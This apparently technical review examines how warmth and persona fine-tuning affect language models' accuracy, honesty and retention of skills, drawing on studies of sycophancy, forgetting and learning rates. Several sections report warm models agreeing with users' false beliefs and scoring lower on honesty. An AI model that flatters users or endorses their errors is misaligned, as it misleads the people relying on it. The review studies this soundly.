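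So a warm tone on every subject lowered honesty without lowering ability. This may be partly because the adaptive data include firm corrections of mistaken users, which the warm data soften. The reply's own result is hard to reconcile with its title, according to which empathy is not to blame for declines in reliability. In the body of the paper, Shi and colleagues say more carefully that the corpus and the choice of tone both contribute.

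### Training for empathy or approval by reward

Shi and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in a single run with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model wrote eight replies to each prompt in a set of emotional messages. A judge model scored how well each reply showed understanding of the user's feelings, expressed warmth and met the user's unspoken need. The reward combined the three scores by their harmonic mean, which stays low if any one of them is low. Smaller terms discouraged long replies and rewarded general quality, including the judge's rating of accuracy, but no part of the reward compared the replies with a correct answer.

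After 500 steps, the model's score for empathy in counselling had risen from 3.6 to 3.9 out of 5. Scores on GSM8K and TruthfulQA held steady, and HumanEval rose from 45% to 49%. TriviaQA fell from 35% to 29%, about two standard errors. Honesty on MASK also fell by 6 points, which could be chance with so few questions. These results suggest that a model can become more empathetic without getting worse at mathematics or code, but one run without a neutral control can't show what caused the drop on TriviaQA.

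In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) rewarded models for replies that Reddit users would be likely to upvote. Like persona training, this method has a bias toward pleasing the reader. They trained six models of up to 8 billion parameters, and when the training prompts came from ordinary chat data, all six did worse on TruthfulQA. They doubt that forgetting was the cause, because MMLU scores fell by one point at most. Three of the six models scored no better than guessing on MMLU before training, so the evidence comes from the other three, whose scores fell by 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0 points.

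### Lost ability and learned agreeableness

A warm model may answer wrongly because fine-tuning erased the relevant knowledge, or because it trained the model to put comfort and agreement ahead of accuracy. The clearest evidence for the second explanation comes from Ibrahim and colleagues' Llama-8B model. After warmth training, it answered 70.5% of plain questions correctly, about the same as before. When the user mentioned feeling sad, its accuracy on the same questions dropped to 58.1%, while the original model stayed at 71.1%. Most of the additional errors were on questions the warm model answered correctly when the user didn't mention sadness, so it had retained the knowledge needed to answer them.

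In their reply, Shi and colleagues partly checked this by adding emotional sentences to the questions they gave their matched-data models. On TriviaQA, the warm Llama lost 5 points and the untrained one lost 4, while the warm DeepSeek lost 1 point and the untrained one lost 4. Warmth training did not make these models more sensitive to emotion. However, the group didn't run this test on the models trained on conversations, which are the closest counterparts to those of Ibrahim and colleagues.

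A system prompt that asks for warmth leaves the weights untouched, so any loss it causes can't be forgetting. When Ibrahim and colleagues gave the original Qwen-32B such a prompt, its accuracy fell by 4.1 points on plain questions and 9.3 points on questions that included a false belief. Those drops are roughly two-fifths and seven-tenths as large as the ones caused by warmth training. Llama-70B, however, improved by 4.4 points on plain questions. Shi and colleagues used nearly the same prompt and saw GPT-4o-mini fall from 91.5% to 84.6% on GSM8K, and Llama-8B from 74% to 58% on TruthfulQA. A warm manner can therefore lower scores on its own, but the effect varies considerably between models.

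To measure how much of the damage comes from agreeing with the user, Ibrahim and colleagues compared answers to the same question with and without a stated false belief. A question that a model gets wrong both times adds equally to both error rates, so it cancels out in the difference between them. Across all versions of the questions, warmth training raised errors by 7.6 points when the user stated no belief and by 11.0 when the user stated a false one. The added tendency to go along with the user's mistake therefore accounts for 3.4 of the 11 points, less than a third.

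The other 7.6 points are harder to classify. Some reflect a looser form of agreement, because many questions in TruthfulQA and the disinformation set hint at a falsehood, and a warm model may go along with it. This can't explain the errors on TriviaQA and MedQA, where the questions usually contain no such hint. Shorter answers explain only a little of the effect. The warm models' answers averaged 734 characters and the originals' 877, and controlling for length reduces the average effect from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

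Excluding refusals from the grading may also have made the warm Llama models look slightly worse on MedQA. The original Llama-8B refused about 5% of the medical questions and the warm one fewer than 1%, so the warm model was graded on questions that the original had refused. Even if it got all of these wrong, they would add only about 3 points to its MedQA error rate. The original Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o hardly ever refused medical questions.

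In one of the printed answers, the warm GPT-4o named the Second World War as the deadliest war in which the United States did not take part, then added that the US "played a significant role in it". The model still had the fact that refutes its answer, but did not use it to check that answer.

Forgetting is still a good explanation for part of the loss in small models. It fits the no-tone results in the reply, and perhaps some of Llama-8B's fall on MMLU. It is a poor explanation for Qwen-32B and Mistral-Small, which lost 10 and 15 points on plain questions but none on MMLU. But MMLU is multiple-choice, and recognising the right answer is easier than recalling it, so these two models may still have lost some recall. Asking them the same plain questions in multiple-choice form would show how much.

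Another easy test would be to add a prompt that asks for accuracy, which can change what a model prefers to say but can't restore facts it has lost. Such prompts work well on models that haven't been fine-tuned for persona or style. In Shi and colleagues' tests, one raised the original Llama-8B's honesty on MASK from 50% to 85%. *FIGS* (2026) reports that a similar prompt reduced sycophancy in all eight current models it covers, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but seven of the eight also failed more often to acknowledge users' feelings when they should have. Ibrahim and colleagues did not try such a prompt on their warm models, so nobody knows how many of the 15 points Mistral-Small lost it would recover.

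A developer may be able to avoid the problem by changing the training conversations. Cheung and Yang argue that warmth and compliance go together because they occur together in the data, where users seldom push back and the assistant seldom has to be kind and firm at once. They rewrote the users' messages to be more disagreeable and the answers to be warm but calming. All four models became warmer and complied with fewer harmful requests than before training. Cheung and Yang did not measure factual accuracy in free text, so it is not yet known whether a model trained this way would correct a sad user who thinks London is the capital of France.

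## How training on style can disturb unrelated skills

Style data with accurate content can damage other skills only indirectly. The training may change weights that other skills depend on, alter how answers begin and how long they run, push the model toward text it would rarely have written, or hide knowledge that is still in the weights. These explanations overlap, and several can apply to one model. Nearly all the evidence comes from training on facts, mathematics, code or general instructions, so the claims here about personas are mostly predictions.

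### Shared weights and opposing gradients

One training step on style data changes the weights by $-\eta \nabla L_{\text{style}}$. For a small step, a first-order expansion, which treats the loss as a straight slope near the current weights, gives the effect on an old task such as maths:

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta - \eta \nabla L_{\text{style}}) \approx L_{\text{old}}(\theta) - \eta \, \nabla L_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{style}}$$

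The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. The style step also lowers the old task's loss if the sum is positive, but raises it if the sum is negative.

In a model with only two weights, a style gradient of (3, 1) and a maths gradient of (−2, 1) have a dot product of 3 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = −5. One style update at a learning rate of 0.01 therefore raises the maths loss by 0.05. The change in the first weight adds 0.06, and the change in the second subtracts 0.01.

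*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) computes these products for the individual weights of language models, using non-persona data. The product was negative for 50% to 75% of the weights and positive for the rest. The sum was negative, as expected in models that were forgetting.

The formula leaves something out. A model that is already good at maths sits near a minimum of the maths loss, where the gradient is almost zero, so the first-order term predicts almost no harm. The next term then matters:

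$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^2\, \nabla L_{\text{style}}^{\top} H \, \nabla L_{\text{style}}$$

Here $H$ holds the curvature of the old task's loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes. Suppose the maths gradient is zero and the curvature is 100 along the first weight and zero along the second. The step above moves the first weight by 0.03 and raises the maths loss by ½ × 100 × 0.03² = 0.045. Ten such steps move the weight by 0.3 and raise the loss by 4.5, a hundred times as much.

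Style data could disturb unrelated skills more than other data does, because the same few habits recur in every example and may keep pushing the weights in the same direction. The ordinary content of the answers, such as correct code in a warm reply, should counteract this. No persona study has measured either effect.

Li and colleagues provide some evidence that curvature matters. They trained Llama-2-7B on ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations without a persona, and its MMLU score fell from 40.5% to 26.1%. With sharpness-aware minimization, which favors weights whose loss stays low under small changes, the score was 40.1%. But they ran ordinary training for two epochs and sharpness-aware training for only one, to equalize compute, so the shorter training may account for part of the difference.

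Gradient conflict has been less useful for predicting how much a model will forget. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) finds that forgetting increases as two tasks' gradients become more opposed, but it studies simulated electrical circuits and presents gradient overlap only as a local diagnostic. *Geometry Conflict* (2026) covers 1,820 pairs of non-persona tasks in language models. Its measure of conflict between two tasks had a correlation of 0.02 with the immediate change in the old task's score.

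Forgetting is avoidable even when skills share weights. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) argues that a large enough model can learn new data without changing its predictions on old data, provided the loss includes some of the old data. In plain SFT on a persona dataset, the loss includes old data only by accident.

### Answers that begin differently or stop sooner

Early work on chat models suggested that training on style leaves a model's knowledge largely unchanged. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had chat models write answers, then checked how the base model each was trained from ranked every token, given the same preceding text. For Llama-2-7B, the base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three.

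In three such pairs of models, only 5% to 7% of the tokens ranked below third. Many of these were words like "However", "Thank" and "Remember", and the models in each pair differed most near the start of an answer. Words that carried facts mostly stayed the same.

A small share of changed tokens can still have large effects, because each token depends on the ones before it. A few different words at the start can determine whether a model works through a problem or states an answer at once. Lin and colleagues gave the raw model the chat model's preceding words at every position, so the 77.7% figure doesn't show what the raw model would have written by itself.

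A model can work out 17 × 24 by first writing 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, so that it only has to add two numbers. If it is fine-tuned to reply as a ship's captain with just "Four hundred and eight, matey!", it has to produce the product without writing any working. It may then get the answer wrong even though it could still do each step.

A model trained on a terse or chatty persona should therefore lose more on free-form maths than on multiple-choice tests, and its score should recover if the tester supplies the first line of working. No persona study has tried supplying that line. The DeepSeek model's 27-point fall on GSM8K after Shi and colleagues trained it on old ChatGPT answers would fit this explanation. But the explanation can't account for the falls that Maiya and colleagues measured in Llama on MMLU and ARC, because those tests involved no written reasoning.

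Training on long answers can also lead a model to invent facts. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) started with models that had only learned to predict text and trained them on general instruction data, not personas. One dataset had 1,000 long, detailed answers, and models trained on it often began an answer correctly and then invented facts to extend it. Models were more factual when trained on versions of those answers that GPT-4 had shortened.

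In fully fine-tuned models, human evaluators traced 87% of the invented phrases to training examples about similar concepts. For example, one answer about the longest and shortest words in English included material from an example about the longest basketball tournament. With LoRA, the share was 13.9%, and the changes in wording were concentrated in the first 5% of each sentence.

A model trained to play a talkative captain on tales of invented ports might likewise name one of those ports in answer to a real geography question. That prediction is untested for personas. Padding is unlikely to explain the errors of the warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained, since those models gave shorter answers than the original models did.

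Newer studies disagree about how much a model's ability depends on such surface habits. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) bans instruction-tuned models from using a single common token, such as the comma or "the". The models could have written the same content without commas, but they gave much shorter and less informative answers. This was not forgetting, because their weights had not changed. A persona that disrupts how a model usually lays out an answer might have a similar effect.

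*What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial than the results on stylistic tokens suggest. Answer length alone is also a poor guide to accuracy. In *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, standard SFT on one reasoning dataset produced longer answers than all the other methods but was much less accurate.

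### Responses the starting model would rarely write

SFT has the strongest effect on tokens to which the starting model assigns low probability. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model. A perplexity of 5 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with LoRA on the same coding or maths problems but with answers from different sources. The table shows the average relative change on tasks outside the training data, none of which involved personas.

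| Training answers | Perplexity, coding | Change on other tasks | Perplexity, maths | Change on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | 4.83 | −34.7% | 2.45 | −14.1% |
| Reference answers, rephrased by the model | 1.69 | −5.3% | 2.11 | −1.1% |
| The model's own correct answers | 1.16 | +3.1% | 1.34 | +0.3% |
| Reference answers, improbable tokens skipped | – | −0.2% | – | −0.3% |

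For the last row, Wu and colleagues excluded tokens from the loss if the model gave them a probability below 40%. These made up about a fifth to a quarter of all tokens. Excluding them protected the other skills about as well as training on the model's own answers did, which suggests that the improbable tokens caused most of the damage.

This remedy would probably defeat the purpose of persona training, because it would skip the very words that make an answer warm or piratical.

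Shenfeld and colleagues frame the same idea in terms of KL divergence on the new task, the measure that predicted forgetting in their language models. They tested it most directly in a small image network that had to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for a picture of a 4, so many sets of labels were equally correct. SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when they chose the correct labels closest to the network's existing predictions, but much more when they chose arbitrary correct labels.

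In that network, KL divergence predicted forgetting far better than the alternatives. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, and changes in the network's internal activity accounted for 52% to 55%. Shenfeld and colleagues say they can't yet explain why a large divergence on the new task harms performance on old ones.

On the old task itself, the connection is much tighter. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) shows that if the model had fully learned the old task, the rise in its loss equals the average KL divergence between its old and new predictions on that task. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a limit on the fall in score from the divergence on old-task prompts. For a score between 0 and 1 and answers of $H$ tokens, its argument gives

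$$\text{fall in score} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} H \, \overline{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where $\overline{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average divergence per token. With 200-token answers and a divergence of 0.0001 per token, the score can fall by at most 10 points. At 0.01 per token the limit is 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. A change of voice could easily cause that much divergence, so the formula can't show that a persona is safe.

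Training a model on its own answers does not always prevent forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing*, models trained for two epochs on correct answers from the starting model still forgot a great deal of unrelated material. They forgot little or nothing when the researchers generated new answers at the start of each epoch, which kept the data close to what the model would write at that point in training.

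*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports similarly mixed results from training on invented news articles. Qwen3-8B fell from 85.5% to 75.5% on IFEval after training on the original articles, but to 49.9% after training on its own rephrased versions.

If unfamiliar wording is a main cause of forgetting, training a model to talk like an eccentric pirate should cause more forgetting than training it to be a slightly warmer assistant. Training on dialogue from novels should also cause more forgetting than training on dialogue written by a language model. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) finds that two chat models assigned lower perplexity to answers by GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 than to human-written ones.

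A developer could also describe the character in a prompt and have the starting model write the persona data. But if the developer leaves the prompt out during training, the model again assigns those words a low probability. No persona study has compared these options.

Shi and colleagues found that training on ChatGPT's answers in their original tone did as much damage as training on the warm versions. That fits this account only if the original answers were about as unfamiliar to the models as the warm ones. Measuring the models' perplexity on both versions before training would show whether they were, and would take little compute.

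*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) represents a model as a mixture of an old and a new way of responding, and proves that SFT on new data alone drives the share of the old way to zero. In persona training, unlike training on facts, the developer wants the old neutral voice to disappear. This does harm if some skills are available only in that voice, and experiments are needed to show how often that happens.

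### A fast loss of access and a slow erosion

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, distinguish a fast loss of access to many old facts at once from a slow erosion of individual facts. A single accuracy score combines the two. Their study covered factual recall, not personas.

The researchers trained a small language model on invented biographies of 4,000 people, with facts such as birthplace and employer. They split the possible answers in half, giving the 2,000 people in group A answers from one half and the 2,000 in group B answers from the other. They then trained the model only on 500 new people.

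Recall of the old facts declined slowly when the new people's answers came from both halves. When the answers came only from group B's half, recall of group A's facts quickly fell from almost 100% to 12%, while recall of group B's facts barely fell. Recall of group A's facts then partly recovered, although training never included group A again, and later declined slowly.

At the lowest point, the model still ranked the correct answer first among group A's possible answers for 86% of the facts. It could still pick someone's birthplace out of group A's cities, but it now ranked cities from the other half above all of them.

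A simplified model explains the speed. Each fact's internal representation has a part common to all facts, with weight $\alpha$, and a part of its own. Training on the new facts moves the representation $h_a$ of an old fact $a$ at a rate of approximately

$$\dot{h}_a \approx -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

where $\bar{\delta}$ is the average error signal from the new facts. The right-hand side doesn't depend on $a$, so every old fact moves in the same direction. If all the new answers lie in one part of the vocabulary, their error signals agree and the common push is strong. If the answers are spread out, the signals largely cancel.

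When there are $n$ new facts, the part particular to each one has a weight of only $1/n$. In the simplified model, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $n$ is 128, so the common part has 64 times that weight.

The recovery depends on normalization, which rescales each representation to a fixed length. When the representations share a large shift, rescaling shrinks the part that distinguishes one fact from another. Once the model has learned which answer belongs to which new person, the shift interferes with the new facts too, so further training reduces it. Training does not similarly reverse the small changes specific to each old fact, and these keep accumulating.

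Palit and colleagues then trained OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, on new facts about either invented people or real products. They tracked 422 facts the model already knew, 87% of which it initially recalled under their test. They also tried using singular value decomposition to remove the strongest single direction from the change in each weight matrix.

| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled | Old facts, direction removed | New facts recalled | New facts, direction removed |
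|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing the direction restored most of the old facts, even though it made up only about 15% of the squared size of a typical change. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The model also lost many of the new facts, but the removal did more than undo some of the training. The edited model recalled 79% of the old facts when it had learned 66% of the facts about real products, compared with 72% for the ordinary model at the same stage.

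Training by itself reversed part of the collapse only for the invented people, whose names gave no clue to their answers. A product's type hints at its manufacturer, as a car model hints at a carmaker, so the common push stayed useful for the new product facts and training never removed it.

Examples in persona data have even more in common. "Arr" fits an answer about pasta as well as one about geography, so a shift toward pirate speech helps on every example throughout training. By this account, training on a persona could cause a fast loss of access that more persona training would not reverse. The slow erosion should be mild if the answers contain few new facts, and worse if the model must learn a character's invented world, as with the characters from Kuaishou's team.

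No persona study has tested these predictions. A developer could test them by removing the strongest direction from the weight changes that persona training caused, then measuring both the old skills and the persona. Removing that direction might also remove the persona, which may depend on it.

Palit and colleagues measured recall by checking only the first token of the answer, which calls for some caution in applying their results to persona models. Early in training, OLMo's recall of old facts rose to about 93% because the new documents taught it to answer immediately. A persona could have the opposite effect, since a model playing a captain who starts with "Arr" would fail the test even on facts it can still recall. The results also come from a single pretrained model with one billion parameters, and the two kinds of new facts differ in more than how predictable their answers are.

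### Skills that are easiest to disturb

How much a model forgets may depend more on the skill itself than on the training data. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on randomly chosen answers to 21 kinds of two-option questions, again not persona data, in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*. After training on random answers to science questions, the model still answered other science questions well, but it did little better than guessing when judging whether one sentence follows from another. Forgetting depended mostly on the skill tested, and skills in which the model had little confidence to begin with tended to suffer more. Simple classifiers could still read the correct answers from the model's internal activity, which is further evidence that a skill can be hidden without being erased.

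*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* points to skills that a model acquired late, when its developers turned it from a raw text predictor into an assistant. This table shows Qwen2.5-7B before and after training on the invented news:

| Test | Raw text predictor | Assistant | After training on news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 27.4% | 49.9% | 24.5% |
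| IFEval | 57.2% | 80.7% | 65.8% |
| HumanEval | 56.1% | 78.7% | 69.5% |
| MuSR (multistep reasoning) | 38.1% | 39.8% | 40.7% |

The maths score fell below the base model's, while the multistep reasoning score, which had barely improved beforehand, didn't fall. If persona training follows the same pattern, tests of general knowledge will miss most of the damage.

The existing persona results only partly fit. Humanish, which started as a fully trained assistant, got worse at grade-school maths and following instructions, but its performance on competition maths barely declined.

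## Dataset size, epochs and learning rate

In experiments on medical and general chat data, the learning rate strongly affected how much models forgot. In one of them, a fivefold increase lowered scores on general tests by 31 points and raised the score on the new task by 2. Models also usually forget more with more updates, though the evidence on when most of the forgetting happens is mixed. No persona study seems to have varied dataset size, epochs and learning rate one at a time and also tested skills.

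### How the settings combine

Training changes the weights once per batch of examples, so

$$\text{updates} = \frac{\text{examples} \times \text{epochs}}{\text{batch size}}$$

With 10,000 examples, two epochs and batches of 64, the model gets about 313 updates, roughly what Kuaishou's team used for its role-playing model.

Doubling either the examples or the epochs would give 625 updates, but only new examples show the model the persona in new situations. Extra epochs repeat sentences the model has already seen, and after enough repetition it memorises them.

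With Adam, a common optimiser, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most. At a constant rate of 0.00001, 313 steps could move a weight by about 0.003 if they all went in the same direction, or by about 0.0002 if their directions were random. Persona data may be closer to the first case because the same habits recur across examples.

In the experiments described below, smaller steps do less damage even when the model learns the training data equally well. This effect is missing from the arithmetic above, which might suggest that halving the learning rate and doubling the number of updates changes nothing.

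### The recipes behind the persona results

| Study | Training data | Settings | Loss found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3,667 warm answers | 2 epochs, learning rate 0.00001, LoRA rank 8 (open models) | Error rate up 7.4 points on average; MMLU −8.6 to +1.2 |
| Shi and colleagues, conversations | 15,870 warm conversations | 1 epoch, batches of 32, LoRA rank 16 | −5.6 points on average over seven tests |
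| Shi and colleagues, matched data | 4,803 warm examples | 1 epoch, batches of 32, LoRA rank 16 | −0.7 points on the same tests |
| Kuaishou's team | About 10,000 conversations | 2 epochs, learning rate 0.00001, batches of 64, full fine-tuning | Parallel function calls from 93.0% to 0.5% |
| Maiya and colleagues | Preference data, then 12,000 transcripts | 1 epoch on the transcripts, LoRA rank 64 | MMLU −3.3 to +0.3 for benign personas |
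| Lu and colleagues | 80,000 examples, half without role-play | 1 epoch, full fine-tuning | MMLU −4.0 and −0.6; MATH −5.0 and −4.1 |
| Lai and colleagues | Dilemmas answered in character | 1 epoch, LoRA rank 16 | Qwen: MMLU −1.0, TruthfulQA −3.1 |
| Su and colleagues | 6,000 "evil" answers per subject | 3 epochs | MMLU almost unchanged |

The results in this table aren't comparable enough to show a trend. The largest dataset caused only moderate losses, but half of it was ordinary instructions. In one study, MMLU barely changed after three epochs, while in another, the model lost parallel function calling after two. But the first group didn't test function calling, and the second didn't test MMLU. The rows also differ in starting model, character and source of answers, any of which could matter more than the number of epochs.

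The two rows from Shi and colleagues come closest to an experiment on the number of updates, but the two datasets also had different questions and answers of different ages.

### Five times the learning rate

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed controlled comparison, in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, though they did not use persona data. They chose two datasets, MedCalc and ESCI, because open models do badly on these tasks. MedCalc has 10,100 training examples in which a model reads a patient note and works out a clinical score. ESCI has 49,000 pairs of a shopping query and a product, which the model labels as an exact match, a substitute, a complement or irrelevant.

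The table shows ordinary SFT on MedCalc at two learning rates. The general score is the average of IFEval, GSM8K and HumanEval. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Medical, rate 0.000001 | Medical, rate 0.000005 | General, rate 0.000001 | General, rate 0.000005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 | 54.6 | 62.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 | 57.8 | 78.4 | 54.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9 | 55.1 | 67.3 | 26.6 |
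| Average | 53.4 | 55.8 | 69.2 | 38.1 |

Gemma did no better on the medical task at the higher learning rate and scored 41 points lower on the general tests. Qwen2.5-3B gained 5 points on the medical task at the higher rate, so choosing the lower rate can mean a lower score on the target task.

These gaps are between two fine-tuned models, so they don't measure how much either one lost relative to the starting model. The smaller learning rate probably did some harm too. When Lin and colleagues averaged the weights of the Gemma model fine-tuned at that rate with those of the original, the averaged model's general score was 76.4%, 9 points above the fine-tuned model's. They also kept whichever checkpoint did best on the medical task, so the compared models may have had different numbers of updates.

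Two of the persona recipes use a learning rate of 0.00001, twice the higher rate here, so the learning rate may have contributed to the damage in Kuaishou's full fine-tuning. The comparison is less useful for Ibrahim and colleagues, who used LoRA, because LoRA usually works best at higher rates than full fine-tuning. The next section discusses this complication.

Lin and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the result. They measure learning and forgetting by how well the model predicts text from each source. Suppose training must improve prediction on the new data by a fixed amount $\Delta_\star$. Under their assumptions, the harm to prediction on the old data is at most

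$$k_1 \Delta_\star + k_2 \Delta_\star^2 \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the effective size of each step and $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but leave the first alone, which fits their finding that a low learning rate reduces forgetting without always removing it. The formula is only an upper limit, though, so it doesn't predict how much a particular model will forget.

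A second result, more relevant to style, is that the largest safe step is proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the number of improbable tokens in a typical example. On ESCI, models trained to write only the label tolerated the higher learning rate about as well as the lower one, but models trained to write out their reasoning did not. If this carries over to personas, a pirate persona whose answers contain four times as many improbable tokens as a slightly warmer assistant's would need steps half as large.

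### Giving less weight to improbable words

Lin and colleagues also propose a method called Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting, or TALR, which reduces the influence of improbable tokens. It chooses weights $w_i$ for the tokens, adding up to 1, that minimise

$$\sum_i w_i \ell_i + \tau \sum_i w_i \log w_i$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on token $i$. The first sum favors tokens that the model already predicts well, and the second stops the weight from collecting on a few of them. The solution is proportional to a power of the token's probability, which the method uses directly:

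$$w_i = p_\theta(x_i)^{1/\tau} \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{TALR}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \left(-\log p_\theta(x_i)\right)$$

$N$ is the number of tokens in the batch. TALR recalculates the weights at every step, treats them as constants when computing the gradient, and keeps each one at or above a set minimum. It sets $\tau$ for each batch to the median of the examples' average token losses.

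In the warm pasta answer from the first section, "How" had a probability of 1% and "lower" had 95%. With $\tau = 1$ and no minimum, their weights are 0.01 and 0.95. "How" would then add 0.046 to the sum, about as much as "lower", instead of 4.6. Its weight rises as the model learns to give it a higher probability. Lin and colleagues compare this to a curriculum that starts with easy material.

The next table shows results on MedCalc, averaged over the three models. L2 regularization penalises distance from the starting weights, FLOW gives less weight to examples that are hard for the model, and Wise-FT averages the weights of the starting and fine-tuned models.

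| Method | Medical, rate 0.000001 | General, rate 0.000001 | Medical, rate 0.000005 | General, rate 0.000005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 53.4 | 69.2 | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| L2 regularization | 50.6 | 69.7 | 55.5 | 39.5 |
| FLOW | 46.9 | 69.2 | 55.3 | 45.0 |
| Wise-FT | 19.8 | 72.7 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| TALR | 50.1 | 71.7 | 54.2 | 50.2 |

At the higher rate, TALR recovered 12 of the 31 points lost on the general tests but lowered the medical score by 1.6 points. Ordinary SFT at the lower rate scored 19 points higher than TALR at the higher rate on the general tests and less than a point lower on the medical task. At the lower rate, TALR lost more points on the medical task than it gained on the general tests. A developer would do well to try a smaller learning rate first.

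For a persona, TALR has the same drawback as skipping improbable tokens, since it also holds back the style. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a small test with training data that contained a hidden preference for owls. Ordinary SFT passed the preference on most strongly, while a method that weights the training data by the model's confidence left the model closest to its original state. The paper presents this as a benefit because the preference was unwanted, but it would be a failure for someone training an owl-loving character. The test covers only one preference, but it suggests that methods that protect a model from surprising text also keep it from acquiring a personality.

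Another limitation is that changing the weight of a token can only weaken or strengthen what the model learns from it. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) therefore trains a LoRA addition normally, freezes it and then learns how strongly to apply it at each token. If $h$ is the input to a layer, the output becomes

$$Wh + \lambda \, \Delta(h)$$

where $\Delta$ is the trained addition. A $\lambda$ of 1 applies it in full, 0 switches it off and a negative value pushes the other way. This improved on ordinary SFT and on token weighting in tests of mathematics, code and general skills. Applied to a persona, it might turn the captain down in the middle of a calculation and up again for the greeting, but that is a guess, since the experiments involved no personas.

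### Why small steps do less damage

A model trained at a low learning rate might forget less only because it has learned less. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, tested this by comparing models at the same training loss. They trained four 1-billion-parameter models on general assistant conversations, not persona data, for up to 30,000 updates. They measured the models' old skills with six multiple-choice tests, including ARC, HellaSwag and WinoGrande.

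At any given training loss, the models trained at higher rates scored lower on the old tests. Their internal activity had also moved further from the starting model's. Rofin and colleagues measured this as an average angle,

$$\text{MPA} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \arccos \sigma_i\!\left(Q_{\text{base}} Q_{\text{FT}}^{\top}\right)$$

where the rows of each $Q$ are the $k$ main directions of activity in one layer and $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th singular value of the product. Two identical models have an angle of zero.

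They then found that, along a single update, the angle grows roughly in proportion to the length of the step, but each further increase in length lowers the loss by less. As an invented example, suppose a step of length $\alpha$ lowers the loss by $2\alpha - \alpha^2$ and turns the model's activity by $\alpha$. A step of 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.19, so the activity turns by 0.53 units for each unit of loss removed. For a step of 0.8, it turns by 0.83 units, over half as much again. A model that reaches the same loss in longer steps therefore ends up further from where it started.

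The starting model's sharpness, or the curvature of its loss, had the same effect as the learning rate in these experiments, with sharper models drifting more at a fixed rate. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of pretraining, and Rofin and colleagues found that models became sharper as the rate fell and forgot more in later fine-tuning. In SmolLM3-3B, forgetting jumped at exactly that point. It is less certain that lowering the rate caused these changes. When they continued pretraining this model for 2,000 steps with and without lowering the rate, sharpness did not rise in either run, possibly because the runs were short and used different data.

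If they are right, a learning rate of 0.00001 may be low for one model and high for another, which is one more reason not to compare rows in the table of persona recipes.

Two smaller studies had similar results, though neither used persona data. *Forgetting in Language Models* trained tiny English models on Spanish until they all reached the same loss. Lower learning rates caused less forgetting, with diminishing returns. When old data was mixed in, a high rate did little harm and reached that loss much faster. In *What Will My Model Forget?* (2024), models learned corrections one example at a time. They forgot some old answers at every learning rate tested, and more at higher rates. The lowest rate caused the least forgetting, but fewer of the corrections stuck.

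### How forgetting grows with updates and data

Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, was more pessimistic about what a developer can control. He trained Llama 2 7B Chat with LoRA at six ranks from 8 to 256, on either general instructions or recent news. Each run lasted 260 updates and repeated no examples. He measured forgetting by how poorly the trained model predicted the tokens that the original model rated most likely to come next in Wikipedia articles.

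Forgetting rose in a straight line as the fine-tuning loss fell:

$$L_f = -c\,L_{ft} + s$$

The slope $c$ was 1.73 for the instructions and 1.06 for the news, so lowering the fine-tuning loss by 0.1 added about 0.17 or 0.11 to forgetting. This line accounted for 95% and 97% of the variation. Kalajdzievski also fitted forgetting to the number of trained parameters $P$ and updates $N$:

$$L_f(P,N) = -C\left[\left(\frac{a}{P}\right)^{\alpha} + \left(\frac{b}{N}\right)^{\beta}\right]^{\rho} + S$$

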